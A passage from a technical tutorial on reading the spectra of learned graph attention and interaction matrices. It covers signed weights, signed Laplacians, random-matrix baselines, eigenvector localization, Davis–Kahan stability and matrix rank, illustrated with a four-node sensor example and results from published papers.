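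The general proof uses an energy, a single number computed from all the features. Di Giovanni and colleagues split W into a part with positive eigenvalues and a part with negative ones. The energy is the sum of squared differences between neighbours along the positive part, minus the same sum along the negative part, plus terms that do not involve the edges. The network's updates move the features in the direction that lowers the energy fastest, which makes the network a gradient flow. Neighbours therefore attract each other along the eigenvectors of W with positive eigenvalues and repel each other along those with negative eigenvalues.

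This requires A and W to be symmetric and the layers to be linear, although the steps that encode the input and decode the output need not be. With a non-linear function such as ReLU, the energy still falls, at least for small steps, but the exact results for very deep networks no longer hold. Those results also depend on adding each layer's input back to its output. Without this, each layer multiplies a pattern by τλμ, and the smoothest pattern, which has λ = 1, comes to dominate. The network then smooths its features whatever the eigenvalues of W. Graphs whose nodes form two groups with edges only between them are an exception, because they also have an eigenvalue of −1.

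After training linear networks of this kind, Di Giovanni and colleagues compared the largest positive eigenvalue of W with the size of its most negative one. They also measured how uneven the features were across edges, relative to their overall size, before and after the layers. Homophily is the tendency of neighbours to have the same label:

| Dataset | Homophily | Positive eigenvalue ÷ negative one | Unevenness, after ÷ before |
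|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Chameleon | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Pubmed | 0.80 | 2.43 | 0.35 |
| Cora | 0.81 | 9.58 | 0.19 |

Training produced stronger negative eigenvalues where neighbours tend to differ, but even there the features became smoother overall, though less so. On the Wisconsin dataset, where neighbours also tend to differ, the linear network reached 82.8% accuracy against 51.6% for Kipf and Welling's design. On Citeseer, where neighbours tend to agree, the two were nearly level at 76.4% and 75.9%. The networks differ in more than one way, so the gain is not all due to repulsion. But the result shows that a network with no negative entries in its node-mixing matrix can still push neighbours apart, and that this cannot be seen from that matrix's spectrum alone.

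### How attention weights become negative

A softmax weight can fall close to zero but never below it, so a graph attention network can ignore a neighbour but can subtract its features only through W. Bo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Low-frequency Information in Graph Convolutional Networks*, replaced softmax with tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Their network, FAGCN, computes

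α_ij = tanh(gᵀ[h_i ‖ h_j])

h_i′ = ε h_i + Σ_j α_ij h_j / √(d_i d_j)

where g is a trained vector and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its own features a node keeps. There is no W between these steps, and the term ε h_i stays the same if M changes sign. The sign of α_ij therefore has a definite meaning: a positive weight adds the neighbour's features to the node's own, and a negative one subtracts them.

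Suppose two sensors with values 50 and 60 are joined by a single edge, and ε is 0.3. A weight of 1 in both directions gives 75 and 68. The difference shrinks from 10 to 7, and the order of the sensors reverses because each takes more from its neighbour than from itself. The eigenvalue for the difference is therefore −0.7. A weight of −1 in both directions gives −45 and −32, so the difference grows to 13 and its eigenvalue is 1.3.

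Bo and colleagues tested the idea on artificial graphs of 200 nodes in two classes. Two nodes of the same class had a 5% chance of sharing an edge, and the chance for nodes of different classes ranged from 1% to 10%. As edges between classes became more common, adding neighbours' features gave less accurate classifications and subtracting them gave more accurate ones. FAGCN, which can do both, was the most accurate on every graph.

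This does not show that its weights were positive within classes and negative between them. As in the original graph attention network, the score inside the tanh is a number p_i for node i plus a number s_j for node j, and tanh keeps its sign. In the four-node matrix, node 1 gives node 2 a positive weight and node 3 gives node 4 a positive weight, so p_1 + s_2 and p_3 + s_4 are both positive. Node 1 gives node 4 a negative weight and node 3 gives node 2 a negative weight, so p_1 + s_4 and p_3 + s_2 are both negative. But both pairs add up to p_1 + p_3 + s_2 + s_4, which cannot be both positive and negative, so no choice of g can produce these signs in one layer.

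Later designs use similar coefficients. *Signed Graph Neural Networks* (2022) applies the tanh formula to graphs whose edges already have signs. *Muti-scale Graph Neural Network with Signed-attention for Social Bot Detection* (Shi, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) uses a coefficient between −1 and 1 to find automated accounts, which often differ from the accounts they are linked to.

Negative weights can also appear without anyone designing them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Oversmoothing as Loss of Sign*, show that three common remedies for oversmoothing can be written as signed propagation:

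H′ = (1 − a + b) H + a P H − b Q H

P averages over a node's neighbours connected by positive edges, Q averages over those connected by negative edges, and a and b set the strength of attraction and repulsion. One of the remedies is normalization, which subtracts the average over all nodes from each feature. If this follows the applied four-node matrix, it lowers every entry of the matrix by 0.25, so row 1 becomes −0.140, 0.560, −0.210 and −0.210. The eigenvalue of the constant vector drops from 1 to 0 and the others stay the same, so the contrast between the roads now has the largest eigenvalue. The other two remedies are dropping random edges and adding a layer's input to its output. For these, the negative edges are mostly notation. Dropping an edge can be written as keeping it and subtracting it again, but the matrix that multiplies the features still has no negative entries.

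Wang and colleagues also show why b, the strength of repulsion, needs a limit. If the positive edges connect all the nodes, every node converges to the same average when b is below a critical value, and the features grow without bound for almost any input when b is above it. They also prove a different outcome for a complete graph that is structurally balanced, meaning that its nodes form two groups with only positive edges inside each group and only negative edges between them. If the network caps the features at c and −c and repulsion is strong enough, one group ends at c and the other at −c.

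The signs of the four-node matrix are balanced in this way. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, each step of the equation halves the differences within pairs, multiplies the contrast between the roads by 1.2 and leaves the average unchanged. After ten steps the contrast is about six times its original size, and without a cap it would keep growing.

### What a comparison of signed and softmax attention found

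In *Swarm-Inspired Generation of Collective Behaviors in Graph Dynamical Systems*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network called SIES. It computes attention scores much as GATv2 does, but divides each score by √(d_i d_j) instead of applying a softmax, so the weights can be negative. The weights act as forces in the equation of a damped oscillator, a system that swings back towards rest like a mass on a spring. Each node's features follow this equation over several time steps.

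For comparison, they trained GraphCON-GAT, which has the same oscillator equation but uses softmax. The task was to classify nodes in six graphs where neighbours often have different labels. The scores are percentages, with standard deviations over several splits of the data:

| Dataset | Signed weights (SIES) | Softmax weights (GraphCON-GAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 44.3 ± 1.7 | 39.9 ± 1.8 |
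| Chameleon | 51.0 ± 5.0 | 44.4 ± 4.0 |
| Amazon-ratings | 54.4 ± 0.3 | 54.2 ± 0.3 |
| Roman-empire | 92.7 ± 0.2 | 89.2 ± 0.5 |
| Minesweeper | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 95.7 ± 0.3 |
| Questions | 80.2 ± 1.2 | 78.8 ± 0.6 |

The last two rows show the area under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 50, and the others show accuracy. Signed weights did better on all six datasets, though the gap on Amazon-ratings is smaller than the standard deviation. However, softmax both makes the weights positive and forces each row to sum to one, while the SIES weights can have any total. The comparison does not include a third network with the absolute values of the SIES weights, which would separate the two effects. Ordinary graph networks with non-negative weights beat SIES on two datasets, scoring 45.0 on Squirrel and 55.5 on Amazon-ratings, but they had extra features, such as skip connections, that Chen and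 colleagues deliberately left out of SIES.

They ran a second test in which eight connected oscillators had to settle into a given rhythm, for example with each one an eighth of a cycle behind the last. With softmax weights, the network could not produce such staggered rhythms when the target was not among its training examples. A simplified version of their model helps explain why. It assumes weak coupling and describes each oscillator only by its phase φ_i, its position in the cycle:

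dφ_i/dt = ω + (1/(N − 1)) Σ_j e_ij sin(φ_j − φ_i)

where ω is the speed that all the oscillators have on their own. If oscillator j is slightly ahead of i, a positive e_ij speeds i up and closes the gap, and a negative one slows it down and widens it. If all the weights are positive, every oscillator is pulled towards the others.

Chen and colleagues argue that signs are most naturally read as attraction or repulsion in an equation of motion like this one. The equation describes how a node moves from its current position, so we can tell whether it gets closer to its neighbour. A layer that replaces the old features with M H W has no such reference point. In the full SIES network, though, trained matrices multiply the features before and after the attention weights do. If we flip the signs of both the vector that computes one head's scores and the matrix that follows that head, every weight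 in the head changes sign but the network behaves the same. So even in SIES, we can't tell whether a negative weight means repulsion without taking those matrices into account.

### Laplacians of signed matrices

The simplest equation of motion for attraction and repulsion uses the graph Laplacian. If each node moves towards its neighbours at a rate set by their weights, then

dx_i/dt = Σ_j M_ij (x_j − x_i), or dx/dt = −(D − M) x

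For a symmetric M, a pattern with Laplacian eigenvalue λ is multiplied by e^(−λt) over time t, so it fades if λ is positive and grows if λ is negative. The Laplacian of the raw four-node matrix has eigenvalue 0 for the average, −4 for the contrast between the roads, and 2 for each of the two within-pair differences. The values at sensors on the same road therefore converge, while the gap between the two roads' average values grows at an increasing rate.

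A second version of the Laplacian avoids negative eigenvalues by putting the sums of the absolute values in each row on the diagonal. *Practical Non-Stationary Graph Gaussian Processes* (2026) proposes it for graphs where neighbours tend to have opposite values. In the four-node example every absolute row sum is 4, so the eigenvalues, in the same order as before, become 4, 0, 6 and 6. The contrast between the roads now has the eigenvalue 0. This follows from the formula for a symmetric M,

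xᵀ(D_abs − M) x = ½ Σ_ij |M_ij| (x_i − sign(M_ij) x_j)²

where D_abs holds the absolute row sums. The right-hand side is zero only if nodes with a positive weight between them have equal values and nodes with a negative weight between them have opposite values. That is possible when the graph is structurally balanced, and the signs of the zero eigenvector then give the two groups. With three nodes that all have weights of −1 between them it is impossible, and the smallest eigenvalue is 1.

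Both versions are called the "signed Laplacian", so a reader needs to check which one a paper used. An eigenvalue of zero corresponds to the average of all nodes in one version and to the split between the two opposed groups in the other.

The ordinary version, D − M, can have a few negative weights without having a negative eigenvalue. Zelazo and Bürger (2014), in *On the Definiteness of the Weighted Laplacian*, found the exact condition for a single negative edge by treating the graph as an electrical circuit. Each positive weight is the conductance of a wire, so its resistance is one divided by the weight. Let r be the total resistance between the two ends of the negative edge through the rest of the circuit, which must be connected. If the negative edge has weight −k, the Laplacian has no negative eigenvalues if and only if k ≤ 1/r. (Their abstract reverses this inequality, but the theorem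 is correct.) Franci, Besselink and van der Schaft (2025), in *Singular networks and ultrasensitive terminal behaviors*, added that when k = 1/r, the Laplacian has a second eigenvalue of zero.

Suppose the four sensors stand in a line, with weights of 2 between 1 and 2, 1 between 2 and 3, and 2 between 3 and 4. The resistance from one end to the other is ½ + 1 + ½ = 2, so adding a negative edge between sensors 1 and 4 produces a negative eigenvalue only if its weight is below −0.5. At −1 the smallest eigenvalue is −0.83, and its eigenvector, about (1, 0.41, −0.41, −1), separates sensors 1 and 2 from 3 and 4. Whether a negative weight produces a negative eigenvalue depends on how strongly positive paths connect the same two nodes. In the original four-node matrix no positive path connects the pairs, so the resistance between them is infinite and any negative weight produces a negative eigenvalue.

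Song, Hill and Liu (2019), in *On Extension of Effective Resistance with Application to Graph Laplacian Definiteness*, note that this simple test extends only to graphs where no two negative edges lie on the same cycle. They also prove that the number of negative eigenvalues cannot exceed the number of negative edges. The four-node matrix is within this limit, with four negative edges and one negative eigenvalue. A learned signed matrix may have thousands of negative entries, and computing its eigenvalues is then easier than applying any such test.

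### What a random matrix would show

Even a matrix of random numbers has a largest eigenvalue, so a large value is not in itself evidence of learning. The standard baseline is Wigner's semicircle law, which *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) gives in full. If a large symmetric N × N matrix has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, its eigenvalues fill the range from −2s√N to 2s√N, and their histogram is shaped like a semicircle. For the 207 sensors in Los Angeles and an s of 0.1, the range is from −2.88 to 2.88, and only an eigenvalue outside it needs an explanation other than chance.

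The edge is not perfectly sharp in a finite matrix. Eigenvalues near it are spaced roughly N^(−2/3) apart when s√N is 1, according to *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2023). The spacing is about 0.04 for the sensors, so an eigenvalue of 2.90 would mean little. Four nodes are far too few for the law to apply, but we can count every possibility. There are 15 ways to assign the weights 2, 2, −1, −1, −1 and −1 to the six pairs of nodes, and three of them have a top eigenvalue of 4, so a value that high would occur by chance one time in five.

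An eigenvalue inside the range doesn't rule out a real pattern. *Asymptotic behavior of eigenvalues of large rank perturbations of large random matrices* (2025) gives the rule for a random matrix plus a pattern whose own eigenvalue is θ. With σ = s√N, the pattern produces an eigenvalue outside the range only if θ is greater than σ, and that eigenvalue is θ + σ²/θ. For the sensors, σ is 1.44, so a pattern with θ = 1.2 produces no eigenvalue outside the range, while one with θ = 2 produces an eigenvalue of about 3.04, which overstates the pattern's strength.

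A pattern can cross this threshold even when its effect on each weight is too small to see in single entries. If the sensors form two equal groups, with a small weight w added within groups and subtracted between them, θ is N times w. The groups become detectable once w exceeds s/√N, or about 0.007, which is 7% of the standard deviation of the noise. A small nonzero average can also cross the threshold. If the entries average 0.02 instead of zero, an eigenvalue appears at about 4.64, far outside the range, and its eigenvector is nearly constant. Subtracting the average entry first prevents this false alarm.

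*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) applied random matrix theory to the weights of trained networks. Because weight matrices are rarely symmetric, the paper used the Marchenko–Pastur law, which covers singular values. For a square matrix, this law gives the same upper limit of 2s√N. An analyst who symmetrizes M should measure s afterwards, because averaging two independent entries divides s by √2. For the sensors, this lowers the limit to 2.03.

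*From SGD to Spectra* (2025) uses the Marchenko–Pastur law to describe weights before training, so that later departures from it show what training has changed. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) treats values outside the law's range as directions that matter for the task, but the law supports only the weaker conclusion that such values are unlikely in a matrix of independent random entries. For graphs, *The Wigner's Semicircle Law of Weighted Random Networks* (2020) proves that the eigenvalues of a random network's normalized Laplacian also follow a semicircle if the network's nodes have enough connections.

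The semicircle or the Marchenko–Pastur law is a reasonable baseline for an interaction matrix that starts out as independent random numbers, but it can be badly wrong for attention scores. In the original graph attention network, the scores p_i + s_j form a matrix of rank at most 2 even before training. With 207 nodes and no mask, one singular value must be at least 146 times s, while the limit for independent entries is about 29 times s. An untrained network would therefore exceed the limit fivefold. Softmax changes the spectrum again, so the safest baseline for an attention matrix is the same network with random weights, run on the same input.

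## What the eigenvectors show

An eigenvalue outside the noise range is evidence of a pattern in the matrix, and its eigenvector shows how each node contributes to that pattern. Since the eigenvector has one entry per node, an analyst can draw it on a road map, with one colour for positive entries, another for negative ones, and bigger dots for entries that are larger in absolute value.

### Groups, contrasts and large entries

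For a symmetric M and an eigenvector v of length one, the term λvvᵀ contributes λv_i v_j to the weight between nodes i and j. If λ is positive, this contribution is positive when v_i and v_j have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. The signs therefore divide the nodes into two groups, and v is a contrast between them. In the four-node matrix, the contrast (1, 1, −1, −1) contributes 1 to each weight within a pair and −1 to each weight across pairs.

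If λ is negative, the rule reverses. Nodes 1 and 2 have a weight of +2 between them, the largest in the matrix, but opposite signs in (1, −1, 0, 0), which has eigenvalue −2. Once normalized, this eigenvector contributes −2 × (1/√2) × (−1/√2) = 1, the other half of their weight. The opposite signs here therefore indicate a positive connection between the two sensors rather than a conflict.

Similarly, in *Large Scale Cross-Correlations in Internet Traffic*, strongly correlated pairs of routers have opposite signs in eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. A correlation matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but a small eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of the routers' traffic that hardly varies, such as the difference between two routers whose traffic rises and falls together.

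When an eigenvector is scaled to unit length, the squares of its entries sum to 1, so v_i² is node i's share of the pattern. If the weight between nodes 1 and 2 rises from 2 to 3, the leading eigenvector becomes proportional to about (1, 1, −0.78, −0.78), and nodes 1 and 2 together have a 62% share.

Softmax can reverse this ranking. After softmax, the group eigenvector of the same matrix is (1, 1, −2.39, −2.39), so the pair with the stronger connection has the entries that are smaller in absolute value. In a row-stochastic matrix, the entries of every right eigenvector with an eigenvalue other than 1 average to zero when weighted by the nodes' long-run shares. Nodes 1 and 2 have larger shares, so their entries must be smaller to balance the others. The left eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 contains these shares, so we need it to find the nodes that dominate a row-stochastic matrix.

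### Long-run importance

These shares, π_i, satisfy π_j = Σ_i π_i M_ij, so a node is important if important nodes put weight on it. In the example with the stronger pair, the shares are 0.353 each for nodes 1 and 2 and 0.147 each for nodes 3 and 4. Averaging each column of the matrix, which counts only direct weight, gives 0.262 and 0.238. The long-run difference is larger because a random walk has a 3.4% chance per step of leaving the first pair, compared with 8.1% for the second.

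PageRank's random jumps, which keep the shares unique, also change their values. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), which ranks the tokens in a language model's memory, gives the formula, with π as a row:

π = (1 − α)u + απM

Here α is the probability of following the weights rather than jumping, and u gives the probability of landing on each node after a jump. With α at 0.85 and equal probabilities in u, the shares in the example become 0.290 and 0.210, so the jumps cut the difference between them by more than half. If u covers only a few chosen nodes, the result is personalized PageRank, which measures importance relative to those nodes.

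Erel and colleagues tested long-run importance in vision transformers, where the nodes are patches of an image. They removed patches in order of importance by setting their columns in the attention matrices to zero, and measured how quickly the models lost accuracy on 5,000 images. The scores below are areas under the accuracy curve, relative to the intact model, so a lower score means that the ranking found patches the model needed more:

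| Model family | Random order | Column sums | Long-run importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| CLIP | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| DINOv1 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Long-run importance did best in every family, but column sums already provided most of the improvement over a random order.

If the raw scores are symmetric, the leading eigenvector adds no information beyond the row sums, because each node's long-run share is proportional to the sum of the exponentials in its row. In the example, these sums are 21.8 and 9.1, which give shares of 0.353 and 0.147.

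Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a traffic forecasting model in *Lightweight and Interpretable Transformer via Mixed Graph Algorithm Unrolling for Traffic Forecast*. The model learns a symmetric graph with non-negative weights, so the graph's leading eigenvector has entries of only one sign, which they interpret as each node's importance. Over 24 hours of data from a 358-node network, the top nodes stayed largely the same, and their entries changed mainly during the morning rise in traffic. Qi and colleagues concluded that the model identified critical congestion hubs.

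The attention weights have the form k_ij / √(s_i s_j), where k_ij is the similarity between two nodes' features and s_i is the sum of node i's similarities to its neighbours. Multiplying the attention matrix by the vector with entries √s_i returns the same vector, so on a connected graph this vector is the leading eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1, whatever the similarities are. Ranking nodes by their entries in it therefore ranks them by total similarity to their neighbours, and an untrained model would produce such a ranking too. Qi and colleagues also plotted traffic around four top-ranked nodes and saw disturbances spread from them to their neighbours, but showing that this is specific to top-ranked nodes would require a comparison with low-ranked ones.

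### Why energy falls as the eigenvalue rises

Another way to describe an eigenvector is by its Dirichlet energy, which measures how much its entries differ between connected nodes. For a symmetric M this is

vᵀ(D − M)v = ½ Σ_ij M_ij (v_i − v_j)²

where D has the row sums d_i on its diagonal. If v is an eigenvector of M with length one, then vᵀMv = λvᵀv = λ, and therefore

vᵀ(D − M)v = Σ_i d_i v_i² − λ

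The first term is a weighted average of the row sums. If every row has the same sum d, the energy is d − λ, so a plot of energy against eigenvalue is a falling straight line. In the raw four-node matrix, d is 0, so each energy is minus the eigenvalue. After softmax, d is 1 and the energies are 0.161 for the contrast between the pairs, 0 for the constant vector and 1.700 for the within-pair differences.

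With unequal row sums, the order of two energies is still fixed if their eigenvalues differ by more than the largest row sum minus the smallest. Even when they differ by less, the energies often stay close to a straight line, because an eigenvector that covers many nodes averages over their row sums. For a random symmetric matrix with 207 nodes and entries with a standard deviation of 0.1, the energies would typically be within about 0.14 of a straight line, while the eigenvalues span nearly 6. So a falling plot, such as the one Alisetti and colleagues show for InterGAT, is not by itself evidence of what the network learned.

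Computing the energy with the Laplacian of the fixed road graph is more informative, because the algebra does not determine the answer in advance. If the only roads are between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, the leading learned pattern, which is the contrast between the pairs, has an energy of 0 on the road graph because it does not change along any road. Each within-pair difference has an energy of 2.

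Papers' definitions of the energy can differ by a factor of two. The sum over all i and j counts each pair twice, so the formula above includes a ½. Qi and colleagues sum over edges, which counts each pair once, so they don't need the ½. Alisetti and colleagues use the full double sum without the ½, which gives twice the value of vᵀ(D − M)v, although their formula equates the two. The factor doesn't change the shape of a plot, but it matters when comparing values between papers.

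Negative weights can make the energy negative, because a difference between two nodes joined by a negative weight lowers the sum. In the four-node contrast, each of the four pairs across the groups has a weight of −1 and a difference of 1, so the energy is −4. Low energy can therefore mean either that the vector is smooth or that it changes most where the weights are negative.

### How many nodes an eigenvector covers

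The inverse participation ratio, or IPR, measures how concentrated an eigenvector is. For a vector of length one,

IPR = Σ_i v_i⁴

If all N entries have the same size, each squared entry is 1/N and the IPR is 1/N. If only one entry is nonzero, the IPR is 1. *Random matrix analysis of localization properties of Gene co-expression network* (2010) explains that 1/IPR is roughly the number of nodes that contribute significantly. Some papers instead multiply the IPR by N, and others use the name for its reciprocal.

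The exact average IPR of a vector pointing in a random direction is 3/(N + 2), according to *Nonequilibrium quantum states emerging from flippable spins in random networks* (2025). This is higher than the minimum of 1/N because the vector's entries vary in size and the fourth power emphasizes the large ones. The 3 comes from the normal distribution, whose average fourth power is three times the square of its variance. For the 207 sensors, the average is 0.0144, about three times the minimum of 0.0048. The standard deviation is about 0.0016, and with 207 eigenvectors a few will be well above the average by chance. An analyst who singles out the highest IPR should therefore compare it with the highest one from each of many random matrices.

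For four nodes, the baseline is 3/6 = 0.5. The vector (1, −1, 0, 0) has the same IPR, so an eigenvector spread equally over two of four nodes is no more concentrated than an average random direction. If the constant vector is an eigenvector of a symmetric matrix, the others are at right angles to it. *Moments of the inverse participation ratio for the Laplacian* (2015) averages over only those directions, which gives a baseline of 3(N − 1)/(N(N + 1)). This is 0.45 for four nodes, but for 207 nodes the difference between the two baselines is negligible.

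Asymmetric matrices need a different IPR baseline for their complex eigenvectors. Benigni, Coste and Dubach (2026), in *The delocalization of eigenvectors of real elliptic matrices*, proved this for the real elliptic Ginibre ensemble, a family of asymmetric random matrices with normally distributed entries. An eigenvector's IPR approaches 3/N if its eigenvalue is real and 2/N if its eigenvalue is clearly complex, with values in between for eigenvalues very close to the real line. Eigenvectors with real eigenvalues therefore look more concentrated than the rest, even though every entry of the matrix is random.

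### Concentrated eigenvectors without learning

These baselines assume that most entries of the matrix are non-zero, but masking sets most entries of an attention matrix to zero. For example, suppose a hub is connected to nine other nodes and each edge has a weight of 1 or −1. Whatever the signs, the largest eigenvalue is √9 = 3, and the hub accounts for half of the sum of the leading eigenvector's squared entries. The eigenvector's IPR is 0.28, which is far above the random baseline if the hub is part of a large graph, but it reflects the number of edges, not the weights.

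The same thing happens in random graphs. *The Spectral Edge of Constant Degree Erdős-Rényi Graphs* (Hiesmayr and McKenzie, 2023) proves that in very sparse ones, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues concentrate around nodes with close to the maximum number of edges and decay exponentially away from them. This extends an earlier result that applies up to an average of about 2.6 ln N edges per node, which is about 20 for a graph the size of Cora. Cora's average is 4. The theorems are for very large graphs with edges placed at random, so they can only suggest what to expect in Cora. *Semilocalization for inhomogeneous random graphs* (2026) shows that the top eigenvectors can also concentrate around single nodes in graphs where some nodes have more edges on average than others.

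*On the extremal spectral properties of random graphs* (Martínez-Martínez and Méndez-Bermúdez, 2025) simulates graphs with random positive and negative weights, which are closer to a signed learned matrix. When nodes had few edges, the eigenvectors were typically concentrated on about three nodes. When nodes had an average of 100 edges each, the eigenvectors spread over a number of nodes proportional to the size of the graph.

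Besides sparsity, hubs and a varied diagonal can concentrate eigenvectors on a few nodes. *Spectra of "Real-World" Graphs* compared two kinds of graph, each with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges. When a few hubs had many of the edges, the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues were concentrated on those hubs. In graphs with randomly placed edges, the leading eigenvector was the least concentrated. In *Localization of eigenvectors in random graphs*, Slanina (2014) gave every node exactly three edges and a random self-weight, which sets its diagonal entry. The share of concentrated eigenvectors approached 100% as the variation in these self-weights grew.

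Alt and Timhadjelt (2026) proved in *Critical Erdős-Rényi digraph* that the eigenvectors of directed random graphs are spread out whenever their eigenvalues are away from zero, even if the graphs are sparse. Symmetrizing a sparse directed matrix can therefore create concentrated eigenvectors that the original did not have.

Most of these results are for unnormalized matrices, and softmax changes the effect of hubs by making every row sum to one. A suitable baseline for a masked matrix therefore has the same mask and normalization, but random weights in place of the learned ones. If the same nodes still stand out when the IPRs are recomputed, the graph is enough to explain why.

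### Eigenvectors that rotate into each other

Even a correctly computed eigenvector may not be a stable property of the network. Its sign is arbitrary, which is harmless if the analyst aligns the signs before comparing two runs. Repeated eigenvalues are a bigger problem because the choice of eigenvectors depends on the software. In the four-node matrix, the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue −2 can be (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), which each cover two nodes and have an IPR of 0.5, or (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), which each cover all four nodes and have an IPR of 0.25.

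Exact ties between eigenvalues are rare in trained matrices, but near-ties have much the same effect. If the weight between nodes 1 and 2 changes from 2 to 2.01, the tie breaks and the eigenvectors are the two-node ones. Suppose instead that this weight stays at 2, the weights between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 4 become −0.99, and those between 1 and 4 and between 2 and 3 become −1.01. The eigenvalues are then −1.98 and −2.02, and the eigenvectors are the four-node ones. Whether the patterns look local or global therefore depends on changes of 0.01, which are far smaller than one would expect between two training runs.

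The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far an eigenvector can turn when the matrix changes. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a convenient version for symmetric matrices. If M changes to M̂ and the corresponding eigenvector v changes to v̂, the angle θ between them satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖M̂ − M‖ / gap

where ‖M̂ − M‖ is the largest singular value of the change, and the gap is the distance from v's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue of M. The classical version uses a gap between the eigenvalues of M and those of M̂. This one needs only the eigenvalues of M, so an analyst can calculate the gap before retraining.

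In the four-node matrix, the gap for the leading eigenvector is 4. A change of size 0.5 can turn it by at most 14.5 degrees, since sin θ is at most 0.25. For either eigenvector with eigenvalue −2, the gap is 0 and the theorem gives no limit. Large matrices have many eigenvalues that are nearly equal. In the random matrix with 207 nodes, the average distance between neighbouring eigenvalues is about 0.028. To guarantee an angle below 30 degrees for a typical eigenvector, the random changes to individual weights could have a standard deviation of at most about 0.0002, compared with 0.1 for the weights themselves. The theorem covers the worst case, so eigenvectors may turn less in practice, but those in the crowded middle of a spectrum are poor candidates for interpreting individually.

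The solution is to treat eigenvectors with close eigenvalues as a set and compare the subspaces they span, meaning all the vectors that they can form in combination. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) notes that the original theorem is about subspaces for exactly this reason. For d eigenvectors, Yu and colleagues' bound becomes

√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_d) ≤ 2√d ‖M̂ − M‖ / gap

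where the gap is now the distance from the whole set to the other eigenvalues. For the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue −2, it is 2 instead of 0. The angles are easy to calculate. Put the eigenvectors from one run in the columns of V and those from the other in the columns of V̂, each with length one. The singular values of V̂ᵀV are the cosines of the angles. For the two-node and four-node versions above, both cosines are 1, so the subspaces are identical, although comparing individual eigenvectors gives cosines of only 0.71.

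Summing each node's squared entries across the whole set also measures concentration, and the result does not depend on the choice of eigenvectors within the set. In the four-node example every node gets ½, so no node stands out. Yu and colleagues prove a similar bound for singular vectors, using gaps between squared singular values, so the same approach works for asymmetric attention matrices.

### A principal component drawn on a molecule

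*Extending the RANGE of Graph Neural Networks* (Caruso, Venturin and colleagues, 2025) draws the leading pattern of each attention head directly onto a graph. Its network predicts the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. In ordinary networks of this kind, atoms exchange information only within a cutoff distance. RANGE adds "master nodes" that collect information from every atom and send it back. In each head, atom j sends information to a master node with aggregation weight α_j, and atom i receives information from it with broadcast weight β_i. Apart from a non-linear step in between, the weight of atom j in the update of atom i is β_i α_j. Each master node therefore adds one term uwᵀ to the matrix of weights between atoms, where the output pattern u contains the broadcast weights and the input pattern w contains the aggregation weights.

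Caruso and colleagues studied docosahexaenoic acid, a fatty acid with 56 atoms. For each of 16 heads in the last layer, they made a table of aggregation weights, with one row per configuration of the molecule and one column per atom, and a second table of broadcast weights. Both tables used the weights for the one master node that is always fully active. They then applied a singular value decomposition to each table and coloured each atom by its entry in the first right singular vector. The result describes what a head's weights have in common across configurations, unlike a decomposition of an N by N matrix.

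Each head typically had one dominant singular value. The patterns differed between heads and covered atoms far apart in the molecule. Caruso and colleagues interpreted this as each head clustering atoms in its own way. The main figure shows three "hand-selected" heads, but the supplement shows all 16, so readers can check whether the three are typical.

The dominant singular value is weaker evidence of a strategy than it looks. Attention weights are never negative, and the described method does not subtract each atom's average weight, so the first pattern mostly reflects those averages. Suppose a head had no strategy and gave each atom a new random positive weight in every configuration, with a standard deviation equal to the mean. With many configurations, the second singular value would still be only about 13% of the first. The differences between atoms within the first pattern are more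 informative, but a simple average over configurations would show nearly the same differences. Subtracting the averages first would show how a head's attention changes as the molecule folds and unfolds.

RANGE's average force error on this molecule was 25.7 meV/Å, compared with 36.0 for the best version of the same network without master nodes. That is good evidence that long-range communication helps, but it doesn't test whether the coloured patterns explain the predictions.

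## What low rank and full rank imply

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of terms of the form uwᵀ that add up to it. If we ignore its non-linear step, RANGE adds one such term per master node to the weights between atoms. With three master nodes, each head has at most three long-range patterns, whether the molecule has 20 atoms or 2,000. Neither a high nor a low rank shows how many relations a network has learned.

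If M has rank r, the singular value decomposition gives row i as

row i of M = σ₁u₁(i) w₁ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r(i) w_rᵀ

If the attention matrix has rank r, every node's list of incoming weights is a combination of the same r lists, and only the amount of each list differs between nodes. The raw four-node matrix has rank 3 because its fourth row is minus the sum of the other three, so the incoming weights of any three sensors determine those of the fourth.

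### Rank does not count links

Suppose 206 sensors form 103 pairs, and each sensor puts a weight of 1 on its partner and 0 on everything else. This network is very simple, with only 103 edges, but its attention matrix has full rank because no row is a linear combination of the others. The identity matrix, in which no node influences any other, also has full rank. If instead each of 207 sensors puts a weight of 1/207 on every sensor, all 42,849 weights are non-zero, but the matrix has rank 1 because its rows are identical.

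Duan, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-Training Identification of Graph Winning Tickets in Adaptive Spatial-Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, trained traffic models in which every sensor connects only to one central sensor. On five large datasets, these models could match or beat models that connect every sensor to every other. The matrix of this star-shaped graph has rank 2 for any number of sensors. If each sensor also puts a weight of 1 on itself, the rank rises to the number of sensors, although the links between sensors are unchanged.

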